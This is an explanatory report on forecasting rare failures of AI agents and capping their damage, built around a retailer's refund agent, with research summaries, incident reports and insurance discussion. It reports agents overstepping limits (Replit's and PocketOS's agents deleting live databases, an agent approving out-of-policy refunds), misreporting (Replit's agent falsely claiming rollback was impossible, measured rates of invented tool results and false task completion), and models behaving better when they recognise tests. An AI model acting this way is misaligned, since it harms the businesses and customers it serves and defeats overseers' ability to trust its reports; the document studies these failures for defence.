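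The retailer could use software to compare the agent's decisions with those that staff made at the time. But if the staff got 1% of the old cases wrong, the file contains 300 wrong answers, while the test is meant to find only about three failures by the agent. Someone would have to check every disagreement by hand to find those failures. This is still much less work than checking every case, though it misses any case in which the agent and the staff made the same mistake.

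Any change to the agent weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that the only way to be confident in a repair seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards. A retailer that adds a sentence to the agent's instructions after 30,000 clean tests has a similar problem, since one added instruction made Claude Code's work worse.

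Multiplying individual agents' failure rates can underestimate how often they fail together, because the same input may fool them all. Suppose three agents vote on each refund, and each would pay the wrong person once in 1,000 requests. If their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong only about three times in a million. But if one message in 10,000 is confusing enough to fool all three, the true rate is more than 30 times higher, and a test of 3,000 requests has about a three in four chance of containing no such message.

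Butler and Finelli argued that when aircraft software has several separately written programs vote, the programs can't be assumed to fail independently. They cited an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by some inputs being harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is probably hard for another too.

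### What the 3/n rule takes for granted

All this arithmetic assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the agent will meet. Littlewood and Strigini stress this, and add that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. If the retailer's staff write 300 test messages by rewording 30 old ones, the test contains closer to 30 independent cases, and the limit is nearer 10% than 1%. The limit also doesn't apply to angry customers if the staff leave them out of the test.

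Even a perfectly random sample can miss a whole kind of case. If one request in 1,000 comes from an executor returning a dead relative's purchases, a sample of 300 requests will contain none of them 74% of the time. The agent may mishandle every such request. The 3/n rule allows for this, because failures on 0.1% of requests fit within its 1% limit on the overall failure rate. A forecast that improves on 3/n needs extra information, and the newer methods can go wrong in how they get it.

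### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test that records only success or failure doesn't show how likely the agent was to fail. An agent might refuse two customers who each ask for a refund that the policy forbids. Yet if the retailer repeated the requests many times, the agent might pay the first customer once in 100 runs and the second once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such differences to forecast failures that had not yet occurred in any test.

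The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behavior. Sampling many responses to the query gives an estimate. If the behavior is writing one particular sentence, the probabilities the model gives to each token in that sentence provide the exact figure without sampling.

The next step is to rank the queries in the test set. In a set of 1,000, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest elicitation probability, about two in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

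ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Many distributions look alike at their upper end, and for one common type the line is a good approximation. The last step is to extend the line to the rarity that matters, for example one query in 100,000.

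Suppose, with invented numbers, that one refund message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻³ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻². The exponent shrinks by a third, from −3 to −2, when the messages are ten times rarer. If the line holds, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to −1.33 and then −0.89. One message in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−1.33), or about 5%, and one in 100,000 at least 13%. The retailer should expect about one message a month with at least a 5% chance of getting a forbidden refund, even if the agent refused all of the only 1,000 messages tested.

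The same line gives the chance of at least one failure, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all the queries. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is very likely to cause a failure, because many small probabilities add up.

In their main experiment, they had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each query, they measured the probability that four Claude models would respond with a specific harmful sentence. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%.

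The other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, because the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. A forecast of one in a trillion when the truth is one in 100 million does little harm. Forecasting too low is the dangerous kind of error. Overall, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

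The probability of one exact sentence is a narrow measure, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100, and sometimes 500, responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

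This version is closer to what a refund desk would need, because many different sequences of tool calls can lead to a wrong payment. But running each of 1,000 messages a hundred times takes 100,000 runs, equal to ten months of requests. Jones and colleagues suggest saving most of that work by stopping early on queries that clearly won't rank near the top.

They also tested the method on ordinary use, with no one trying to misuse the model. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a power-seeking or self-preserving action. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the model choosing that answer were off by 0.05 on average. As they acknowledge, a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior on open-ended prompts, and the model did not use any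 tools in the experiment.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on only ten data points. A different random sample of queries gives a different top ten, and so a different line. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so they did not study what happens when the queries change, for example because attackers learn which ones work.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

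OpenAI's researchers took a more direct approach to making test inputs resemble real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with users' conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. A separate grader model then checks each response for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The share of responses with a given misbehavior is the forecast of its rate after release, and the same grader later measures the actual rate.

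The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

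| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicated was not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

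Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The forecast in the first row is impressive because the rate had tripled since the previous model. The forecast in the last row was too low by a factor of 21, and repeating the previous model's rate would have been much closer.

The simulation beat that simple alternative in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score, so the researchers found no support for their first hypothesis, that their forecasts would be more accurate. The simulation did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the alternative in 8 of 11 such categories. Across three releases, it also predicted the direction of changes that large 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation got 92% of directions right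 and the usual test got 54%.

This record is better than the tie suggests, because the old rate can never be used to predict a change, and a manager about to install a new model mainly wants to know what will change.

Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' past messages in the simulation. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as real use. The differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the simulation generated responses with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. A retailer could make the same comparison by replaying last month's requests with its current agent. If the replay doesn't reproduce last month's failures, a forecast made the same way for a new agent deserves little trust.

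Real conversations also look less like tests to a model than invented ones do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it classified at least 98.9% of those from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a traditional test will make it look safer than it is.

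Few organizations have a million conversations on file. To see how well outsiders could forecast, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise using 100,000 conversations for each of three models from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Old conversations from other services' users are therefore of some use in forecasting, though the result applies to chat and may not carry over to agents.

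#### Does it work for agents that use tools?

The main forecasts are based on ChatGPT conversations, some of which use tools such as the browser. They exclude Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), business customers, and any conversation with an attached file. Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and nobody can let an untested agent make real payments to see what a payment tool would return.

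Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the agent's tools on about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own staff. The simulating model had access to the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and a read-only connection to network services. To check the realism, they showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

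When GPT-5.4 replayed its own trajectories with simulated tools, its rates of misbehavior were similar to the real ones. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but do not compare those forecasts with what happened after its release. So there is good evidence that simulated tools can look realistic, but much less that they lead to accurate forecasts. Refund tools, perhaps an order lookup, a policy search and a payment call, are simpler than a programmer's and should be easier to imitate. It would be harder to imitate events that rarely appear in the old records, such as a payment system timing out after sending the money.

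The method is also limited by sample size. The researchers wanted to be 95% confident that their audit had missed no important new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. This threshold is 20/n, which is weaker than 3/n because a single occurrence of something unfamiliar is easy to overlook. For a month of refund requests, it would be 1 in 500.

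Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They propose to sample risky conversations more heavily in future and correct for the oversampling in the calculation.

### Training a model to fail predictably

The method of Jones and colleagues can forecast failures too rare to appear in a test, but only if the line fitted to the test queries still holds for rarer ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how it might not. Suppose that nearly all the messages to a refund desk come from ordinary customers, and one in 1,000 comes from a professional fraudster. A test of 300 messages will usually contain no fraudster. Its ten riskiest messages will then come from confused or pushy customers, and the line will describe how risk grows among those customers. Fitting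 the line differently would not help, because the test contains no information about fraudsters.

They divide the forecast's error into parts. One is noise from the random sample, which tends to make the forecast too high and may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. Another comes from the shape of the risk scores. If the scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, the forecast is too low. A kind of query missing from the test set lowers it further.

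Schwarzer and Niekum found a case of this in real data. They took WildChat prompts labeled as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Their solution is to change the model so that the simple forecast becomes accurate. At each step of training, they split a large set of prompts at random into a small group, which stands in for the test set, and a large group, which stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the small group's highest scores, extend it, and measure how far the large group's highest scores are from it. Then they adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared error. A penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary responses.

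Without a further safeguard, a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score, a rule they call an improving-only mask.

The method was tested on a game in which a small language model is told never to reveal a password and each prompt is an attempt to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords kept out of training, the method cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank roughly eightfold. Training the model simply to be safer, or correcting the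 forecast without changing the model, cut the squared error by less than a factor of 6.

The second experiment was less clear-cut. A simulated agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to perform better did about as well, at 15. The new method did better only after the researchers also corrected both forecasts for their remaining bias, which raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

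In the password game, the training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. When leaks are that unlikely, the quality of the forecast hardly matters. A gentler version of the method, which changes the model as little as possible, is therefore a better test of whether predictability can be trained separately from safety. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, roughly halving the typical error on a log scale. The forecast improved in 33 of 40 sets of toxic prompts. Even so, a forecast that was too low by a factor of 60 before training might still be too low by a factor of 8 afterwards.

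The risk score considers only the first token of the response, so a model could evade it by learning to reveal the password a little later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this. In 8,064 longer responses, the untrained model leaked the password 388 times and the trained one never did. The training can also go badly. In early runs on the toxic prompts, the penalty was applied at the wrong point in the response, and the models stopped giving sensible replies.

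Nobody has yet shown that this works for a refund agent. The language models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, most of the tasks were artificial, and the only agent tested was the one on the grid, which isn't a language model and uses no software tools. A retailer that rents a model from an AI company usually can't train it this way, so the supplier would have to. The training also needs a large set of prompts that includes the rare, dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful to someone who has collected such a set once and then needs many forecasts from small samples.

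### Kinds of case that the sample lacks

Extrapolating from risky queries and training for predictability both depend on a signal that rises as the agent gets closer to failure. The retailer can measure such a signal for some refund failures by running a doubtful request 100 times and counting how often the agent pays, or, if the supplier provides token probabilities, by checking how close the agent came to writing $6,000 instead of $60. Other failures, such as paying a customer twice after a timeout, have no such signal. The double payment depends on the state of the payment system at that moment, and nothing in the customer's message indicates that it will happen.

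Simulated deployment counts actual failures, so it doesn't need a signal of this kind. But it does need enough conversations for the failures to occur, and graders that can detect them. It is probably the most practical of the three for a retailer with a year of requests on file, at least for failures that happen more than once in a few thousand requests.

All of these methods work only for kinds of case that appear somewhere in the data. If the retailer can name a missing or scarce kind, it can easily add cases of that kind to the test. Gift-card orders make up 2% of requests, so a random test of 300 requests contains about six of them. If the agent handles all six correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate for gift-card orders is still 39%, which is almost no information. If the retailer instead selects 300 gift-card orders and the agent handles them all correctly, the limit falls to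 1%, or 2 of the 200 such orders in a month. The desk receives 300 gift-card orders in six weeks, so they are probably already on file.

The retailer can do the same for orders from abroad, very large refunds and customers who mention a lawyer. Each group needs its own 300 cases, and someone has to think of the group first. February's records won't include a type of fraud invented in March. The retailer can only limit in advance how much such a fraud could cost, and watch for it once the agent is live.

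## Can a company cap the damage from behaviour it cannot predict?

Insurers calculate the expected loss from a risk by multiplying its frequency (how often a loss occurs) by its severity (how much each loss costs). Suppose half of the refund agent's errors are payments the policy forbids and half are refusals of valid claims. With a success rate of 98%, the agent makes forbidden payments on 1% of requests, or 100 a month. At $60 each, they cost the retailer about $6,000 a month.

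The severity of failures is much easier to establish than the frequency of rare ones, which can take 30,000 failure-free tests. To show that no refund can exceed $100, an engineer can check the payment system's settings and try to send $101. The limit still holds when the supplier changes the model.

Capping the size of each error also makes weak evidence about how often errors happen more useful. After 300 clean tests, the agent could still be paying the wrong person 100 times a month, and without a cap any of those payments could be for $6,000. A cap of $100 per refund limits the expected loss to at most 100 × $100 = $10,000 a month, as long as the live requests resemble the tested ones.

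### Limits outside the model, and requests to it

A limit holds no matter what the agent does only if software outside the model enforces it, as with the $100 cap. The table lists the usual measures and what each needs to work.

| Measure | What it limits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nothing for certain | The agent's cooperation |
| Narrow permissions | The systems and records the agent can reach | Correct settings |
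| Spending cap | Money per refund, per day or per month | A payment system that rejects the excess |
| Step limit | The length and running cost of a run | Surrounding software that counts the steps |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Actions nobody can undo | Software that holds the action, and a person who really checks it |
| Separate test and live databases | Damage during development | An agent with no access to the live one |
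| Backups | Permanent loss of data | Copies the agent can't delete |
| Stop switch | Damage after someone notices a problem | Someone who notices, and a switch outside the agent's control |

Step limits are useful against loops. A refund takes three or four steps, so a limit of ten would stop an agent that keeps searching for the same order and running up computing fees. But a step limit can't prevent a single harmful step. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live databases of a company called PocketOS, along with the backups, in nine seconds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), the agent broke its safety rules and used an access token that carried too many permissions. The backups offered no protection because the same token let the agent delete them.

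Engineers choose whether approval depends on the agent. If the agent decides which refunds are risky enough to show to a person, it can misjudge one and send it unchecked. The payment system can instead hold every refund above $50 until an employee releases it, whatever the agent decides. The protection then depends on how carefully the employee checks. The retailer can also collect refunds during the day and send the money in the evening. Customers wait slightly longer, but a manager who spots a mistake in the afternoon can cancel the batch.

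A stop switch takes some preparation too. John Bruggeman, security chief of the technology firm CBTS, says a company needs both the switch and someone who knows how to use it, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Romanian news site Știrile ProTV. Stopping an agent may mean blocking several connected processes at once. At the refund desk, queued refunds would still go out that evening if the company shut down only the model, so the switch should also block the payment account.

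Permissions limit an agent's actions but not their consequences. Futurism recounts a case from Sayali Patil, a network engineer, in which an agent restarted a server to fix a slow connection. The restart disrupted three other services that were handling a rush of traffic at the time. The damage from restarting one server depended on the state of other systems, about which the agent had incomplete information.

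Barriers outside the model can also have flaws. A cap meant to hold "whatever the agent does" assumes that the agent won't find one, but some agents have broken into real companies during security tests. The risk is smaller for an agent with three refund tools than for one that can write and run its own code.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the code. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

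Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the app was under a "code and action freeze", and SaaStr's own account reports eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr says Replit's architecture gave users no way to enforce a freeze.

The technical barrier was missing as well. Replit's apps used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realized. When some of the agent's database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that deleted live records. The shared database explains the loss, whether or not the agent "panicked", as SaaStr describes it.

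The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature for database changes. SFist (2025) reported that the database was restored from a backup and that Replit attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination". SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups and that its false answer nearly prevented the recovery. A company that relies on backups should therefore write down how to restore them, and practice doing so, without asking the agent.

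Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on July 20. In a post that SFist reproduces, he called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had started to separate development and live databases automatically. According to SaaStr, Replit also restricted the agent to the development database by default, added one-click restoration, and planned a mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planned mode would enforce a freeze.

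Replit's documentation now describes a separate live database for every published app. With the current kind of database, Replit creates the live one automatically when the user publishes an app that has data. With an older kind, the user has to create it from the publishing settings, so this protection still depends on the user remembering to do so.

Most of the detail comes from one unhappy customer, though the chief executive's post supports the central facts. The case is good evidence that eleven instructions can fail, but not of how often they do. Replit didn't need to know the failure rate to choose the remedy, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, however often it would otherwise have tried.

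### Amazon's outages, in two versions

The reports about Amazon are harder to judge because the company and the press disagree about the cause. The Financial Times reported that a cost-tracking service of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

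Amazon blames user error, a role with misconfigured access rights, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It calls the event extremely limited. One service failed in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It also rejects the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected Amazon Web Services, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second incident happened elsewhere in the company.

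The two versions of the December outage are compatible on the point that matters most for limiting damage, which is that Amazon had a safeguard and a wrong setting let the agent past it. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an experienced engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a live system, and a company that has relied on this hesitation for years may never have written access rules to prevent such deletions.

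In March 2026, the argument turned to a nearly six-hour outage of Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault affected many systems. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions.

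Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had allowed the engineer's error to have "broader impact than it should have".

They also disagree about the remedy. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers need two reviews for each change to 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial contradicts the Financial Times report, but it is consistent with the reset if the two-review rule applies to all changes,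 whether or not engineers used AI.

The public evidence doesn't settle how much the AI tools contributed to the March outages. But even Amazon's account suggests that limiting an agent's permissions may not be enough. The tool in the wiki case didn't need access to the live site, because a person who had access acted on its advice.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

If errors are independent, the monthly loss of $6,000 rarely strays far outside the range from $4,800 to $7,200. A misread policy behaves differently. Imagine that the retailer employs ten clerks and issues a new returns policy, and that each clerk has a 5% chance of misreading it. If they read it independently, the chance that all ten get it wrong is about one in ten trillion, and a single clerk's mistake affects perhaps 1,000 requests a month. Ten copies of the agent run the same model with the same instructions. If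 that model has a 5% chance of misreading the policy, the chance that all ten copies do so is also close to 5%, and the mistake affects all 10,000 requests. The random choice of words can make the copies disagree about borderline cases, but it won't help if the model strongly favors the wrong reading. (Real clerks aren't fully independent either, since one bad training session can mislead them all.)

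Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if an error on one request says nothing about the next and 1 if all requests succeed or fail together. For n requests with an error rate of p, and the same correlation between every pair, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√( n p (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

With 10,000 requests and p = 1%, the standard deviation is 10 errors when ρ = 0 and 100 errors when ρ is only 0.01. The average loss is still $6,000, but the standard deviation of the loss rises from $600 to $6,000. When errors are independent, the monthly error rate approaches 1% as the number of requests grows. With a correlation of 0.01, its standard deviation stays above √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01), or about one percentage point, however many requests there are.

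At the extreme, an agent could make no forbidden payments for 99 months and then wrongly pay every request in the hundredth. Its long-run error rate would also be 1% and its average cost $6,000 a month, but the retailer would lose $600,000 at once, after eight years of good results that would not distinguish the agent from a perfect one.

Milder versions seem to have happened. Știrile ProTV reports that IBM found a customer-service agent that had started approving refunds outside the policy because they brought good reviews. At a drinks manufacturer, an AI system failed to recognize new holiday labels, treated them as a sign of an error, and kept ordering more production until there was a surplus of several hundred thousand units. Both stories are secondhand and lack enough detail to check, but in both the system made the same mistake repeatedly.

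#### What a $25,000 daily cap does

The retailer can limit a shared error with a cap on total refunds. The desk receives about 333 requests a day, worth $20,000. If the payment system refuses to send more than $25,000 a day, the direct loss is at most

$25,000 × the number of days until someone notices

A mistake that starts on Friday evening and is discovered on Monday evening costs at most $75,000. But if the accounts department notices it only at the end of the month, the limit is $750,000, which is more than all the claims the desk would normally receive. The total loss under a daily cap therefore depends on how quickly the retailer notices the mistake. One way around this is to have the agent's authority to pay expire after three days unless a manager has looked at a sample of refunds and renewed it. The limit is then $75,000 even if nobody notices anything, provided the manager doesn't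 renew the authority without looking at the sample.

The daily cap works best against inflated amounts and sudden surges in requests. Suppose fraudsters share a message that persuades the agent to pay $100 each time, and send it 10,000 times in one day. The retailer would lose $1,000,000 without the cap, but the cap stops payments after 250 refunds. Honest customers then have to wait for their money too.

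The cap works badly against an agent that approves everything. If the policy allows 80% of claims by value, the retailer normally pays out $16,000 a day. An agent that approves every claim pays out $20,000, wasting $4,000 a day without reaching the cap. Lowering the cap below $20,000 would catch this but would also block valid refunds on busy days, especially in January. The approval rate is a better signal. If 80% of requests normally succeed, the chance of 28 approvals in a row, about two hours' work, is 0.2%.

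#### Losses that a cap on payments doesn't touch

A spending cap does not limit the damage if the agent misreads the policy in the other direction and refuses every valid claim. The retailer then spends nothing on refunds, while about 267 customers a day go without the $16,000 it owes them. Some will complain, some will dispute the charge with their bank, and some will shop elsewhere. If one in five leaves and each would have brought in $200 of future profit, the retailer loses about $10,700 a day on top of what it owes. The payment system could raise an alarm when refunds fall unusually low, but it cannot bring back customers who have already left.

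The agent can also leak data, because it has to look up orders, which contain names, addresses and purchases. The company can limit this damage with a lookup tool that returns only the logged-in customer's orders. Even if the agent makes a mistake or is manipulated, it can then reveal at most one customer's data per run, and only to someone logged in as that customer.

The cap also doesn't cover what the agent promises. The payment system can block a $6,000 refund, but the agent can still tell the customer in writing that $6,000 is on its way. The retailer could have ordinary code write the confirmation from the payment record, and keep amounts out of the agent's own messages.

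Reputation has no natural ceiling. One strange refusal can spread widely online, whatever the sum involved.

### Who pays for the rest?

A customer who receives a false promise will usually seek compensation from the company whose agent made it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to honor a bereavement discount that its chatbot had described to a passenger, although the airline didn't offer the discount in that form. According to Insure Your Agent (2026), the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

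The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot's statement, not an action by an agent with tools. But a company is probably at least as responsible for a refund its agent refused as for a discount its chatbot described. The retailer should assume that it owes customers whatever the agent wrongly denies them, and perhaps some of what the agent wrongly promises.

The retailer could then try to recover its loss from its suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the European Union's AI Act divides duties among the model's developer, the company that builds the system around it, and the company that uses it. They argue that agents widen the gaps between what these companies know. After a bad refund, the retailer may not be able to tell whether the fault lay in the model, the scaffold or its own policy document.

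The contract may determine who bears the loss, regardless of fault. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid over some recent period, and exclude lost profits. If the retailer pays $2,000 a month for the agent and the limit is 12 months of fees, it can recover at most $24,000, which is less than one day's loss at the cap.

#### Insurers are moving in both directions

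Many older insurance policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they may cover some of its mistakes. Insurers have begun to remove this coverage. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, released exclusions for generative AI that insurers can attach to general liability policies.

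The ISO exclusions matter less to the refund desk than they may appear to. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), they apply to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A refund that breaks the refund policy is none of these. Berkley's exclusion is much broader. It applies to policies for directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties, and removes cover for claims arising from the use or development of AI, including a company's own AI procedures.

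It is unclear how many policies have changed. In July 2026, Insurance Journal asked an executive at Verisk, ISO's parent company, how many insurers were adopting the exclusions. The executive, who had helped write them, didn't know. No leading court case had yet shown how judges would interpret them. *The coverage gap* (aicentral) notes that AIG had told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. By November, Erin Kenneally was warning in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, an interview with Hinton (2026), that many companies had lost cover without knowing it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has an interest in raising the alarm.

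Cyber insurers have largely done the opposite and added explicit cover for AI. Infosecurity Magazine warns that the payouts can be small, and that a policy with a total limit of $5 million might pay $500,000 for an AI claim. Policies also tend to be written for intrusions, so they may not cover a company's own agent deleting records with a valid password, as happened at PocketOS.

Specialist policies are meant to fill this gap. In 2025, Armilla, a startup, began to offer cover for chatbot errors through the Lloyd's market in London. According to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, the cover would have paid in a case like Air Canada's if the chatbot had performed far below expectations. Test records are therefore valuable, because the retailer has to show what it expected. The retailer also could not claim for an agent performing at its usual 98%, however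 much its errors cost. Armilla later raised its limit to $25 million per organization and included autonomous agents (Armilla AI, 2026).

Cowbell's policy, which will be available to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 1, 2027, seems closest to the refund desk's needs. It covers agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, and lists possible losses including misdirected transactions and runaway computing charges, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Another startup, AIUC, combines insurance with a technical standard and an audit in which testers try to make the agent fail. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's prices depend on how safe the system is, so a retailer with firm caps might pay less.

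Shared errors trouble insurers for the same reason they trouble the retailer. If thousands of insured shops rent the same model and an update makes it misread returns policies, they may all claim in the same week. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Some insurers therefore do not cover failures that hit many customers at once.

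Insurance of this kind could cover a retailer for its own agent's odd mistake but not for a fault in the model that thousands of others also use. The retailer would be safer setting the caps so that it could survive the worst permitted loss without a payout. If the manager has to renew the agent's authority every three days, the direct part of that loss is $75,000.

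## How much human review does a required reliability take?

Caps on payments don't stop the refund agent from turning down valid claims. Employees can catch some of those mistakes, along with forbidden payments too small to reach a cap, if they check decisions before they take effect. But checking all 10,000 requests at five minutes each would take 833 hours a month, and the retailer bought the agent to save that work. The retailer therefore needs an oversight policy, a rule for choosing which of the agent's cases a person reviews.

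In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method, READY, for choosing a review policy. They work mainly at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. A company using READY first runs its agent on past cases with known answers and records whether each result was right and how confident the agent claimed to be. It uses half of the cases to look for the cheapest policy that lets the agent and reviewers together reach a required success rate. It then freezes the policy and tests it on the other half, the held-out cases, which nobody has used to make any choice about the system.

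In the simplest kind of policy, software accepts the agent's answer if the stated confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person. The joint reliability is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the success rate among those, and h is the success rate of the reviewed cases. The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − c) times the cost of a review, so the cheapest policy is the one with the least review.

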